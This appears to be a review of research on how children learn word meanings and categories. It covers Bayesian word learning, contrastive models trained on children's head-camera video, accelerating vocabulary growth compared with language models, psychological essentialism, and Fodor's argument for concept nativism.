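The size principle favours the smallest category that includes all the examples, and does so more strongly as the examples accumulate. A learner might, for instance, hear the word "fep" used for three Dalmatians. It would be a strange coincidence for all three to be Dalmatians if "fep" meant dog, but they would have to be if it meant Dalmatian.

The learner calculates the probability of each meaning by multiplying its likelihood by its prior probability, which is how plausible the meaning was before the examples, and then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. In this invented case, the learner knows of 200 animals, including 50 dogs, 10 of which are Dalmatians. The prior probabilities favour the basic level, dog.

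| Meaning of "fep" | Size | Before any example | After one Dalmatian | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian | 10 | 5% | 23% | 61% | 89% |
| Dog | 50 | 80% | 74% | 39% | 11% |
| Animal | 200 | 15% | 3% | under 1% | under 1% |

At first, the meaning "dog" is 16 times as probable as "Dalmatian". There are five times as many dogs as Dalmatians, so each Dalmatian given as an example multiplies the odds in favour of "Dalmatian" by five. Two such examples multiply the odds by 25, which is enough to make "Dalmatian" the more probable meaning. If the examples were instead a Dalmatian, a poodle and a terrier, "Dalmatian" would be impossible, and "dog" would have a probability above 99 per cent.

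Xu and Tenenbaum found the same pattern in preschool children, who were less willing to call other dogs "feps" after hearing the word used for three Dalmatians than for one. Simple association has trouble explaining this, because three Dalmatians are also three dogs. A learner that only counted how often the word accompanied a dog would become more confident that it meant dog.

The calculation depends on its assumption about how the speaker chose the examples. If the child had pointed to three Dalmatians and asked what each one was called, the fact that they were all Dalmatians would not be evidence that the word applies only to Dalmatians. The theory also needs a list of possible categories and an estimate of their sizes. It therefore explains how a child chooses among categories they can already represent, but not where those categories come from.

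### Matching words to things in everyday life

At home, adults talk while many things are in view, and often about something that isn't there. They rarely hold up three clear examples and name them. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out in 1960 that someone who hears a new word could in principle give it endless meanings, such as an object, a part of the object or its colour.

Cross-situational learning is one proposed solution. A child who hears "banana" at breakfast may be unable to tell whether it refers to the fruit, the bowl or the spoon. On other days the bowl and spoon may be different or missing, but a banana is still often present when someone says the word. By keeping track of what tends to be present when each word is said, the child could learn its meaning without a single unambiguous example.

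Children and adults can learn words this way in laboratory experiments, but critics doubt that it works in ordinary life, because a place like a kitchen contains far more possible referents than a laboratory display. Some experiments also suggest that children may guess one meaning and keep it until a later use of the word contradicts it, rather than keep counts for many possible meanings. Verbs are also difficult to learn this way, since children probably need sentence structure to learn many of them.

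Researchers could not answer the first objection with earlier computer models, because they had simplified the scenes by picking out the objects in advance, as with Rakison and Lupyan's network. A model might receive the words "look", "a" and "ball", and a list showing that a ball and a shoe were present. Video from a child's head-mounted camera lets researchers test the idea without picking out the objects for the model.

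### Contrastive training

These tests rely on contrastive training. One network turns each video frame into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for each utterance. Training adjusts the numbers so that a frame resembles the utterance that came with it more than it resembles other utterances. It also does the reverse, matching each utterance to its frame. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, give the loss for one frame in a form equivalent to

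loss = −ln [exp(s₁₁ ÷ τ) ÷ (exp(s₁₁ ÷ τ) + exp(s₁₂ ÷ τ) + …)]

Here s₁₁ is the first frame's similarity to its own utterance, and s₁₂ is its similarity to the second utterance in the batch. The temperature, τ, controls how strongly small differences between scores affect the loss. Vong and Lake set it to 0.07.

In an invented example, a frame shows a ball, and the batch contains the utterances "kick the ball", "eat your banana" and "where's the cat?" Early in training, the frame's similarities to these utterances might be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, respectively. The formula then gives the correct utterance, "kick the ball", a probability of about 18 per cent, and the loss is 1.69. If training raises its similarity to 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged, the probability rises to 94 per cent and the loss falls to 0.06.

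The word "ball" accompanies frames with balls more often than "the" or "kick" does, and the networks learn from this difference as training reduces the loss over thousands of pairs. They get no labels marking "ball" as the important word in the utterance or showing which part of the frame contains the ball. Contrastive training is therefore a form of cross-situational learning that works on real pictures, although it needs mismatched pairs as well as matched ones.

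Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) applied the method to about 60 hours of video from one child to train CVCL, the network whose internal units Ke and colleagues later examined. They tested it by giving it a word and four frames from the child's recordings, only one of which matched the word. CVCL chose correctly 61.6 per cent of the time across 22 categories, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, the network trained on captioned internet pictures, scored 66.7 per cent on the same test, so some of the frames were probably ambiguous. CVCL did less well on new pictures of objects from outside the child's home.

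Success with one child could depend on that child's home or on how the parents talk. Vong and Lake therefore trained separate networks on each of the three children's recordings in the same collection, using automatic transcripts. On a harder test with 41 categories, the best networks for two of the children scored 51 and 49 per cent, and the best for the third scored 43 per cent. In the third child's recordings, the parents often talked to each other about things out of view, which may explain the lower score. Training on about three and a half times as much data from the original child raised the score on the 22 categories only slightly, to 63.2 per cent.

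### More children and better vision

Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, repeated the approach with 2,441 hours of video from 48 children in an enlarged version of the BabyView collection. They also separated learning to see from learning which words go with what is seen, a distinction earlier work had not made clearly. Their model used an already trained vision network whose weights stayed fixed. Contrastive training adjusted only the numbers representing each word and a layer connecting them to the vision network. For each frame, the model compared the utterance with 16 regions and used the best match.

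The vision networks had all learned without labels, some from about 1.7 billion internet pictures and others only from the children's video. On a four-way test with photographs of 60 common objects, the best model with internet-trained vision scored 81.6 per cent. Models with vision trained only on the children's video scored above chance when they had enough data, but they did far worse than the internet-trained models at every amount of data. Their results were similar to those of the earlier networks.

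The internet-trained networks might have had an advantage because the test photographs looked like internet pictures. Frank and colleagues checked this with frames from BabyView recordings that they had not used to train the word matching, and the internet-trained networks still did better. The child-trained networks could sort the original test photographs into categories almost perfectly when they did not have to use names, but they did worse when the model had to learn which words matched which objects in cluttered video.

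The results only partly address the critics' objections. Cross-situational learning can find the meanings of common nouns in natural scenes, but in these experiments it worked well only for a learner that already had good vision. A child's good vision might come from evolution, from months of seeing before learning words, or from both.

Shi, Cai and Stefanov (2025), in *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?*, tried to improve child-trained vision by copying a detail of the human eye. They trained a network to fill in missing parts of a child's video, hiding the areas that would fall in the eyes' blind spots and outside central vision instead of random patches. This was more lifelike and worked about as well as random hiding, but it did not remove the gap between child-trained and internet-trained vision.

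### A few useful sentences

Most of what children hear does not describe what they are looking at. Frank and colleagues used a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether each utterance referred to an object in the frame paired with it. The model found such a reference in 10 per cent of the pairs. The utterance named the object in 7 per cent of all pairs, and most of the other references were phrases such as "look at that!" People's ratings of a sample suggested that the true total was nearer 16 per cent.

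When Frank and colleagues trained their best model on only these useful pairs, about a tenth of the data, its score rose from 81.6 to 88.8 per cent. Removing only the useful pairs sharply reduced accuracy, whereas removing an equal number of other pairs, with utterances of similar length and equally common nouns, slightly improved it. The model therefore learned most of what it knew about nouns from a small part of what the children heard.

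Social understanding might help children pick out these moments, doing some of the filtering that Gemini did in the experiment. Toddlers can notice where a speaker is looking, and those who are more sensitive to such cues tend to learn words faster. So do children who hear more speech about visible things. Frank and colleagues suggest building models that learn for themselves which utterances to rely on.

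When the model trained on all the utterances, including the discarded ones, the numbers it assigned to nouns reflected adults' judgements of how closely words are related better than when it trained on the useful pairs alone. The correlation with those judgements was 0.31 at best. A model that learned only from which words occurred near each other reached 0.45, though the vision-based model still added some information to it. Sentences about absent things may therefore help children learn how words relate, even if they are a poor guide to what the words refer to.

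### Seeing the recordings in order

All these models were trained on the same material many times in random order, whereas a child hears each sentence once, in the order events happen. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, trained BabyCL on one child's recordings in their original order. BabyCL divides the video into events of about three minutes and combines contrastive training on words with two training objectives that use only images.

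| Training method | Score on the 22-category test |
|---|---|
| Shuffled recordings, 400 passes | 57.3% |
| BabyCL, in order | 43.4% |
| In order, with as much repetition as BabyCL but words and frames only | 36.4% |
| In order, with little repetition | 27.5% |

Simply presenting the recordings in order almost eliminated learning. Networks tend to lose what they learned earlier when they train on a long run of similar examples, and a child's video contains many minutes of the same room. BabyCL reduces the problem by storing earlier material and training on it again. The third row shows that this repetition does not account for all of BabyCL's advantage, so its use of events and of video without speech seems to matter too.

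Calling this learning from a single pass is generous, though, because BabyCL's stores can hold material equivalent to 60 per cent of the recording, and the system returns to it repeatedly. When Jiang and colleagues cut the video store to 12 per cent, the best score fell to 38.5 per cent, only one point above the best score of the simpler method in the third row. Children also remember past events, but no one thinks they keep exact pictures of most of what they have seen. The experiment shows that a network can learn some words from experience in its natural order, provided it can store much of that experience and return to it.

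### Why children speed up

Children learn words faster as they get older. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a few years later the same child may repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a handful of times at the zoo. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) measured this change and tested whether language models show a similar one.

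Frank starts from a theory in which each word is a bucket and each time the child hears the word is a drop. The child learns the word when its bucket is full. Vocabulary can grow faster and faster in such a theory even if all the drops are the same size, because many buckets may fill at about the same time. A growth spurt alone therefore does not show that children have become better learners. Frank's model lets the drops grow as the child gets older:

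P = exp(θ − δ) ÷ (1 + exp(θ − δ))

θ = ξ + κ ln(t ÷ 18) + constant

P is the probability that a child says a word, θ is the child's ability, and δ is the word's difficulty. The child's age in months is t, and ξ is the child's general efficiency. The odds of saying the word, P ÷ (1 − P), are proportional to t^κ, where κ is the acceleration exponent.

If κ is 1, the odds grow in proportion to age, and each month of experience contributes the same amount. For example, suppose a child has a 50 per cent chance of saying "spoon" at 18 months. With κ at 1, the chance rises to only 53 per cent at 20 months and 57 per cent at 24. With κ at 11, it rises to 76 per cent and then 96 per cent. According to the theory, a κ of 11 means that a month of experience at age two contributes about 18 times as much as a month of experience at 18 months.

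Frank fitted the model to parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. Each child's parents had completed a standard vocabulary checklist at least three times. Estimates of κ for the five groups ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. A version with κ fixed at 1 fitted much worse. Its estimates of the ages at which children learn the words ranged from 5 months to 254 months (about 21 years), although the checklists cover words that many toddlers say.

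For comparison, Frank trained small GPT-2-style language models on up to 24 million words from transcripts of conversations with children. Because a language model does not say a first word, he measured each word's surprisal, which is higher when the model gives the word a lower probability in context, and how quickly it fell as training data increased. The steepness of this fall, which plays the same role as κ, was close to 1 for most words, with a median of 1.16. When he applied the same method to individual words in the children's data, the medians were between 6.3 and 10.2, and correcting for averaging over many children raised them to between 10.4 and 13.8.

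The models' overall progress followed a scaling law, a regular relation between the amount of data and the loss:

L = E + B ÷ D^β

D is the number of words in the training data, E is the loss that no amount of data can remove, and B and β are constants that Frank estimated. With β at about 0.32, each doubling of the data removes about 20 per cent of the remaining loss above E. This share stays the same however much the model has already learned, whereas the corresponding share for children grows.

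Models that also learn from pictures do not accelerate as children do either. Frank and colleagues compared their word-matching models with estimates, based on parents' reports, of how children would do on the same four-way test. One-year-olds know few of the words, although they have already been awake for longer than the 2,441 hours of recordings. The models began to learn from much less, so they do better than children at first. Children then improve very quickly in their second year, while the models improve more gradually. Connecting words to pictures is therefore not enough to produce the later acceleration.

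### What might cause the acceleration

Maturation is an obvious possible explanation. During the first three years, children's memory improves and they recognise familiar words faster, so they have more time to take in the rest of a sentence. Another possibility is that children learn how to learn words. Smith's training study suggests that a child who has acquired the shape bias needs fewer examples to learn a new noun. Mutual exclusivity helps a child who knows "cup" to work out that "whisk" refers to the unfamiliar object next to the cup, and knowledge of grammar helps children tell words for actions from words for things. Frank considers both explanations plausible, and both could be true.

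A simple increase in input is a less likely explanation. Recordings show no clear change with age in how many words children hear per hour. Parents do not usually adjust their language closely to what a child can understand, and training language models on simpler texts first has not improved them. But the richness of conversation might change as children begin to reply, and a word count would miss this.

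Frank also cites an earlier simulation that complicates the idea of learning to learn. In it, each known word made later ones easier to learn. This changed the timing and shape of vocabulary growth but could not by itself make that growth accelerate. The result may not apply to the shape bias, because a child who discovers that objects with the same name tend to have similar shapes has learned a general rule, not just another word.

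Researchers might separate these causes by studying children who start learning a new language at different ages. If maturation matters most, a four-year-old should learn the first words of the new language much faster than a one-year-old. If the benefit comes from already knowing some of the language's words and grammar, the four-year-old should also start slowly. General habits such as the shape bias would carry over from the first language, though, so a fast start could also come from having learned how to learn words.

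Parent reports limit what can be concluded from the exponent. The forms that Frank analysed record which words a child says, not which ones the child understands. A child may understand "spoon" for months before being able to pronounce it, so better control of speech could look like faster learning of meanings. Parents may also forget words or count a doubtful attempt. These reports agree well with other measures of language ability, but Frank wants direct tests of vocabulary to confirm the result. Three or four reports per child are also too few to estimate one child's exponent reliably, though the evidence for acceleration across the group is strong.

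The comparison with language models is also weak because the exponent describes change with age for children but change with the amount of data for models. Frank treats age as a measure of input because children hear words at a fairly steady rate. But a child's brain and body also change between ages one and three, while a GPT-2 model's design stays the same throughout training. The difference between exponents of 11 and 1 is far too large to dismiss as a detail of the method, but some of it may reflect growing up rather than a better way of learning from words.

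Frank suggests that acceleration may help explain why children need so much less data than language models. By the age of three, a child has heard at most about 30 to 40 million words, while developers routinely train language models on trillions, more than 25,000 times as many. He trained the small models in his study on only as much text as a three-year-old might have heard, so they cannot show what happens at the larger scale. Models trained on far more data can pick up a new word from a few examples in their input, without any change to their weights. Some of the vision-language models that Tür and colleagues tested did this with a single picture and a made-up name. Frank notes that this ability usually emerges only after training on vastly more data than any child receives.

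## Reasoning about hidden causes and essences

A child who hears that an unfamiliar animal is a bird can guess that it hatched from an egg, although nothing in its appearance shows this. According to the theory view, children base such guesses on small theories about how animals, people and tools work. Other psychologists think children need only notice which things are alike and which properties tend to occur together. A similar question arises for language models, which will extend a made-up fact about birds to robins.

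### Categories held together by causes

Asplin (1998), in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, describes people's theories about categories as sets of causal beliefs, probably unconscious, that explain why members of a category have the properties they do. For example, if someone straightens a banana and a boomerang, people still see the banana as a banana, but they see the boomerang as a stick. Both objects lost their curve, so a simple comparison of shapes can't explain the difference. People seem to think that being a banana depends on internal structure, while being a boomerang depends on what the object can do.

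Children also make inferences that go against appearance. *Categories and induction in young children* (Gelman and Markman, 1986) describes an experiment in which Carey showed children aged 4 to 10 a mechanical monkey that banged cymbals. Except for one group of 4-year-olds, the children denied that it could breathe, eat or have babies, although it looked a lot like a real monkey. Carey also found that children were more willing to extend a new bodily property from people to bugs than from bees to bugs, even though bees look more like bugs than people do. She concluded that young children understand other animals' bodies by comparison with people's. Children also know much more about people than about bees, which may contribute to the result.

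### Kind against appearance

Gelman and Markman tested whether children would also look past appearance when reasoning about narrower kinds, such as fish or gold. In one problem, the experimenter showed a child a tropical fish, a dolphin, and a shark that looked like the dolphin. She called the tropical fish and the shark "fish". She said that the tropical fish stays underwater to breathe and the dolphin pops above the water to breathe, then asked how the shark breathes. Adults rated the lookalike pairs 5.49 out of 7 for similarity and the pairs from the same category only 2.46, so a child who relied on appearance would tend to answer wrongly.

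The main experiment involved 59 four-year-olds, divided into three groups, and 20 sets of pictures. One group solved the problems as described. For the second, the experimenter used a label that matched appearance, calling the shark a dolphin. The third group heard nothing about the other two pictures, to check that children didn't already know the answers. Later experiments, with other children aged four or five, varied the labels and the questions.

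| Condition | Choices that followed the label |
|---|---|
| Label and appearance agree | 88% |
| They conflict; hidden property, such as how a fish breathes | 68% (73% in a repeat) |
| They conflict; synonyms or related names, such as "rabbit" and "bunny" | 63% |
| They conflict; arbitrary choice of a coloured dot | 57% |
| They conflict; property that depends on appearance, such as weight | 49% |
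| No information about the other pictures | 53% |

When category and appearance conflicted, four-year-olds used category to infer hidden properties more often than chance would predict. Adults did so 86 per cent of the time, though their questions were harder. In the main experiment, 37 per cent of the children consistently chose by category and none consistently chose by appearance. The rest gave mixed answers, so the average doesn't show that every four-year-old follows a rule of choosing by category.

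The results with synonyms suggest that children were not simply matching identical words. The coloured dots tested whether children use the category only when it is relevant, and their choices there did not differ reliably from chance. But 57 per cent is close to 63, and each group had only 16 children. The questions about properties such as weight are more informative. Four of the 20 children consistently followed appearance. Another four consistently followed the label, even claiming that a large fish weighs the same as a small one. Four-year-olds have apparently begun to learn which properties go with a kind, but many are still unsure.

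### A raccoon made to look like a skunk

In a 1989 study, the psychologist Frank Keil tested whether children aged about five to ten think an animal can change its kind. In one story, as retold by JoVE, a publisher of filmed experiments, a raccoon ends up black with a white stripe and has implanted glands that make it smell like a skunk. Keil asked the children whether it was a raccoon or a skunk. Kindergartners tended to think such animals had changed kind, while fourth-graders said they had not. Children of all ages thought that altered artefacts, such as a tyre made into a shoe, had become something else.

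Five-year-olds judged by appearance in Keil's task, although four-year-olds in Gelman and Markman's often did not, because the tasks required different judgments. Gelman and Markman told children what the animal was and asked what followed from that. Children in Keil's task had to decide what the animal was, and to answer correctly they had to know that its insides and parents matter more than its stripes. Their answers also depend on how large the change is. By four or five, children deny that a porcupine made to look like a cactus has become one, according to *Childhood Essentialism* (Gelman, 2025).

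Asplin repeated Keil's experiment with 15 seven-year-olds, 15 ten-year-olds and 15 adults. A score of 1 meant that the participant thought the thing had changed, 2 that they were undecided, and 3 that they thought it was still what it had been.

| Question | Age 7 | Age 10 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar animal or plant: what is it now? | 1.02 | 1.35 | 1.78 |
| Familiar animal or plant: what will its young be? | 1.48 | 1.73 | 2.27 |
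| Artefact: what is it now? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The trend matches Keil's, but even the adults said more often than not that the animal had changed. Eight participants, four of them adults, consistently said that it had changed but would have offspring of the original kind. They may have taken "What is it now?" as a question about what to call the animal. So the age at which children pass this test depends heavily on the wording, and a low score is weak evidence that someone ignores hidden properties.

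Asplin also included unfamiliar animals, such as the hoatzin, a bird that climbs trees with its wings. Participants judged these much as they judged familiar animals. Asplin took this as evidence that people apply a general rule about living things, because participants could not have learned the answer for each species. But a learner who had noticed that animals generally have young of their own kind could give the same answers.

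### The belief in essences

Psychological essentialism is the belief that members of a kind share something internal that makes them what they are and causes their visible properties. It explains how a four-year-old who knows almost no biology can reason about an animal's hidden nature, which the theory view doesn't. Gelman calls the essence a placeholder, because a child can believe that tigers have one without knowing what it is. The proposal is about what people believe and doesn't imply that species really have essences. Biologists distinguish species by which populations interbreed, not by an inner property that every member shares.

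Besides expecting members of a kind to share hidden properties, people who think in essentialist terms should believe that membership is fixed at birth, survives changes in appearance and has sharp boundaries. Gelman reports that children of four or five already have many of these intuitions. They expect a rabbit raised by monkeys to prefer carrots to bananas, and say that a dog without its insides could not bark. They also think it would be wrong to call a cat and a dog the same kind of animal, even if everyone in some faraway place did so.

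The rabbit example does not show that children understand inheritance, because they might know only that rabbits like carrots and ignore the story about the monkeys. *Like father like son* reports four studies of how children explain resemblance to parents and concludes that preschoolers do not understand biological inheritance. Changing the stories from fathers to mothers and making the task easier did not change the result. A child could still believe that a rabbit is born with a rabbit's nature without knowing how parents pass it on.

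It is also unclear whether essentialism is a single belief. Children who learn that a characteristic is inborn do not necessarily infer that it cannot change. Children's own experience also affects how they reason about inheritance. In a 2025 study that Gelman describes, children aged four to eight predicted whether a child's characteristics would match those of the birth parents or the adoptive parents. Traditionally conceived children were three times as likely as adopted or donor-conceived children to give an essentialist answer.

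Gelman argues that essentialism arises from several general abilities that children apply selectively. She rejects modern science as its source, since essentialism appears before schooling and in non-industrial societies. She also doubts that it follows from using one noun for many things, because children do not essentialise every named category. Parents rarely say that kinds have essences, but they often use generics, sentences such as "Birds lay eggs" that describe a whole kind and allow exceptions. In experiments, hearing generics about an unfamiliar kind of animal made children more essentialist about it. Gelman thinks children mainly learn from language which categories to essentialise, and that language does not create the tendency itself.

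### What an artefact is for

An artefact has a maker and a purpose, so people have less need to suppose it has a hidden nature. According to *To Be or Not to Be* (2026), whether something belongs to an artefact category depends on its intended or current function. A jar used as a vase can become a vase, but a dog used as a pillow is still a dog.

Very young children know what many artefacts are for. In Mandler and McDonough's experiments, most 24-month-olds chose a sink over a bathtub for washing a plate. But a child can know that people wash plates in sinks without thinking that this is what makes something a sink. Keil's task does not settle whether children think an artefact's function makes it what it is, because appearance and function often change together, as when a tyre becomes a shoe.

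In Asplin's study, the reasons people gave suggest that function becomes more important with age. Seven-year-olds mentioned function or behaviour in an average of 1.13 of the four artefact stories, and adults in 1.93. The younger children gave the same verdicts as adults but relied more on how things looked. Function therefore seems to be part of early artefact concepts, but the evidence that it determines an object's category is much stronger for adults than for toddlers.

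Children do distinguish artefacts from animals early in other ways. Gelman reports that by age three or four, they treat animal categories as having stricter boundaries than artefact categories. But Gelman and Markman noted in 1986 that preschoolers did not yet consistently distinguish natural kinds from artefacts when extending properties from one category member to another.

### Labels and properties that vary together

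Vladimir Sloutsky and his colleagues explain Gelman and Markman's results by treating a label as just one more shared property, without assuming that children have beliefs about kinds. A blackbird looks more like a bat than like a flamingo, but hearing the blackbird and the flamingo both called "bird" can outweigh that resemblance.

A rough calculation shows that this could work. Suppose that children choose between two pictures in proportion to their similarity to the third, with the adults' ratings standing in for how similar they look. A shared label adds a fixed amount, w:

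share of choices by category = (2.46 + w) ÷ (2.46 + w + 5.49)

The label's weight, w, has to be about 9.2 to produce the observed 68 per cent, so the label would have to count for more than everything the child sees. The same value predicts 86 per cent when the label goes with the lookalike, close to the observed 88. The calculation treats an inexact seven-point rating as exact, but it shows that choosing by category does not by itself prove that a child believes in hidden causes.

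The same calculation predicts 68 per cent for questions about weight, where the children scored 49. A label that adds a fixed amount to overall similarity cannot explain why it matters which property children are asked about. Sloutsky's account could explain the result only if children relied less on the label, or more on size, when asked about weight. Synonyms are another difficulty, since "bunny" doesn't sound like "rabbit", though children may have learned that the two words go together.

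Sloutsky's group also tried to separate category membership from similarity. They taught children two invented categories, ziblets and flurps, defined by the ratio of an animal's buttons to its fingers. When the experimenters later asked about new properties without giving labels, the children relied mostly on resemblance. Gelman replies that the rule was unfamiliar and difficult, and that the categories were not much like natural kinds. With clearly distinct categories and a simpler rule, children did use category membership. Together, the results suggest that children use a category only when they can identify it easily and have some reason to think it matters.

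Rogers and McClelland replied differently to the theory view, arguing that a network that tracks which properties vary together shows the same shifts in how it generalises, without a separate theory. In the simplified version that Saxe and colleagues analysed, the network at first generalises a new fact about canaries to every item, and later mainly to similar ones. A more flexible network could also learn that size predicts weight, while other visible properties predict how an animal breathes. This would explain the results for weight better than a fixed bonus for labels does. The network would still need experience of the relevant properties, and a child rarely observes an animal's internal organs.

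To separate the accounts, researchers would need to vary causes while keeping similarity, correlations and labels the same. They could show children two groups of unnamed, invented animals, with the same number of shared properties in each group. In one group, something inside the animals would produce their spots and crests. In the other, a farmer would paint on the spots and glue on the crests. If children extended a new internal property more readily within the first group, neither visible similarity nor the correlations in the experiment could explain it. If they extended it equally in both, the result would count against the theory view. A network might also favor the first group if it had learned from earlier experience that painted markings poorly predict an animal's insides, so the best version would use a kind of cause that children had never encountered.

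In *Child categorization*, Gelman and Meyer (2010) favour a composite view in which children use simple theories from an early age but also learn from similarity and association. This view fits the evidence better than an account based on either alone, but it is hard to test unless it specifies when children rely on each.

### Whether language models generalise by kind

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They asked questions such as whether robins are "daxable", given that birds are. Because the property was made up, the models could not simply recall the answer. In half of the 4,032 category pairs, the second category was a kind of the first. In the rest, it was not, and was sometimes similar to the first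 (birds and bees) and sometimes dissimilar (birds and cabinets).

All four models relied on category membership. They gave the right answer for 79 to 90 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and usually extended the property even to members unlike the rest of the category. But similarity also mattered. The models' probability of answering "yes" correlated at 0.59 to 0.68 with a similarity measure based on human judgements. Some of this correlation may reflect membership, because the researchers calculated each category's position by averaging its members. A similarity measure based on word meanings gave weaker correlations, from 0.26 to 0.42.

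The researchers then looked for the part of each model's internal activity that represented whether one thing was a kind of another. They copied this activity from one question into another and checked whether the answer changed as it should. At the best location in each model, this worked for 80 to 85 per cent of a balanced set of pairs, using the measure based on human judgements, but for only 63 to 67 per cent when all the members were dissimilar and all the outsiders similar. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models do not represent kind and similarity separately, but the models' mistakes on these harder pairs could account for some of the drop.

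These questions are also easier in one respect than those given to children. If all birds are daxable and robins are birds, then robins must be daxable. The children in Gelman and Markman's study had to extend a property from one member of a category to another, an inference that is never certain.

Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, tested this second kind of inference and controlled what the models had learned about each category. They invented eight things with names such as "bisder" and "ruper", and arranged them in a hierarchy of pairs and groups of four. Things in the same pair shared the most made-up properties. The researchers never named these groups. They continued training Pythia and OLMo 2 language models on ordinary text mixed with sentences about the invented things, which made up about 2 to 4 per cent of the text.

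One member of a pair also had a property, P, that the training text never attributed to its partner. Things outside the pair had properties of their own, C. The researchers measured how far the model favoured P for the partner:

induction advantage = log p(P) − average of log p(C)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each property after the partner's name. If P had a probability of 0.02 and each C had a probability of 0.005, P would be four times as probable as each C, and the advantage would be the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39.

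The models favoured P, but this preference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, similarities between internal representations were enough to reconstruct the whole hierarchy. Models with more pretraining also generalised more strongly by category, which resembles the trend in children. However, larger models generalised less strongly by category than smaller ones after the same training. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise individual facts more quickly and so have less need to group things. They confirmed that larger Pythia models memorised faster, but did not show that this caused the difference.

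This is good evidence for part of Rogers and McClelland's argument, since the models generalised by category without category names or information about causes. It does not show whether a model would generalise by kind or by similarity when the two conflict, because kinds in this invented world were defined only by shared properties. Both studies used much smaller models than today's leading systems, and the result about size is a reason not to assume those systems behave the same way.

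### Essentialist answers learned from text

A language model's answer that an altered raccoon is still a raccoon may come from descriptions of Keil's experiment in its training text. Even if the story is new, the model was trained on text by people who hold essentialist beliefs, including many generic statements about what birds or tigers are like. It could learn to give an essentialist answer without using any idea of an inner cause to make other predictions. Using invented animals rules out recall of facts about particular species, but the model may still have learned the general rule that an animal's insides matter more than its coat.

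Children also hear this lesson from adults, so learning it from language does not disqualify a model. A stronger test would check whether the model's answers are consistent with one another. If a model treats something inside an invented animal as the cause of its spots, it should predict that removing the cause prevents new spots, that painting over the spots leaves the cause in place, and that the animal's young may develop spots too. It should stop making these predictions when the spots in the story were painted on.

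Pictures would let researchers set kind against appearance, as Gelman and Markman did. Tür and colleagues tested only how vision-language models extend new names, and found that the models did so mainly by shape and parts. Researchers could show a model an invented animal, one that looks like it but has a different name, and one that looks different but has the same name, then ask about both breathing and weight. If the model relied on the name equally for both, it would be using the label much as Sloutsky's account describes. If it relied on the name for breathing and appearance for weight, it would be doing what some four-year-olds have begun to do.

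## How a learner can acquire a concept it could not express before

Xu and Tenenbaum's theory of word learning explains how a child decides whether "fep" means dog or Dalmatian, but only if the child can already think about both. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that all concept learning has this limit. In his view, someone who seems to learn a new concept is really choosing among concepts they already have, so most human concepts must be innate. Few people accept this conclusion, but the flaw in the argument is hard to identify.

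### Fodor's argument

Fodor published several versions of the argument between 1975 and 2008. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, responds to one that runs roughly as follows:

1. People learn a concept by forming hypotheses about what it applies to and testing them against evidence.
2. People can state a hypothesis only in terms of concepts they already have.
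3. Most concepts that a single word expresses, such as dog, are basic, meaning that no combination of other concepts defines them.
4. To test the correct hypothesis about dogs, people would therefore already need the concept of a dog.
5. So people do not learn most of their concepts.

Suppose an experimenter uses "dax" for anything that is small or red. Someone who already has the concepts of small and red can combine them, guess that "dax" means "small or red", and check the guess against examples. But if dog is a basic concept, the only accurate hypothesis about what it applies to is that it applies to dogs.

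The third premise relies on a long record of failed attempts to define concepts. Fodor found hardly any that anyone had managed to define, apart from technical ones such as "prime number". He also rejected prototypes as a substitute for definitions, because they do not combine the way concepts do. For example, combining the prototypes of a brown thing and a cow does not produce the prototype of a brown cow.

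*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) notes that Fodor counted even carburettor as an innate concept. He thought that the concept becomes available for thought only when the right experience triggers it. This triggering involves no reasoning from evidence, so he did not count it as learning. In 1981 he admitted that he was not convinced, but by 2008 he went further and claimed that people cannot learn even a combination such as "green or triangular". To form the hypothesis that a concept means "green or triangular", he argued, a person must already be able to think "green or triangular". He suggested instead that people learn a prototype, and that a purely biological process in the brain then turns it into a concept.

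### Which premise to reject

The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have prepared people for every future culture and invention. His objection is a good reason to suspect a mistake, but it doesn't show where the mistake is. Laurence and Margolis complain in *Radical Concept Nativism* that earlier replies to Fodor generally fail to explain how anyone acquires a new basic concept.

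Carey rejects the first two premises. Animals learn many things without testing hypotheses. A rat that feels sick after eating a new food will avoid that food without needing to consider any other explanation. Young indigo buntings, which later navigate by the stars, watch the night sky turn and store the pattern of stars around its centre of rotation. After seeing a planetarium sky turn around a different point, they treat that point as north. The birds could learn any of a huge number of patterns, but their brains contain no list of them in advance.

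Rule and Piantadosi reply that a bunting may already have a concept of north and learn only where to find it. It is also unclear whether the bird has a concept at all, since it uses its representation of north only to navigate. The buntings are therefore a good counterexample to the claim that all learning is hypothesis testing, but weaker evidence about concepts. In *Learning Matters*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) also reject Fodor's claim that concept learning is impossible, pointing out that people can learn by memorising things or being told about them.

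Carey's main example of an easily learned concept is kangaroo. A child who sees a kangaroo for the first time can store what it looks like and form the concept "same kind of animal as that", without defining kangaroos or choosing the concept from a list. The child's essentialist beliefs supply the rest of the concept. Even if "same kind as that" is itself a combination of older concepts, as a defender of Fodor could answer, the child could not have put it together before meeting a kangaroo, because "that" refers to a particular one.

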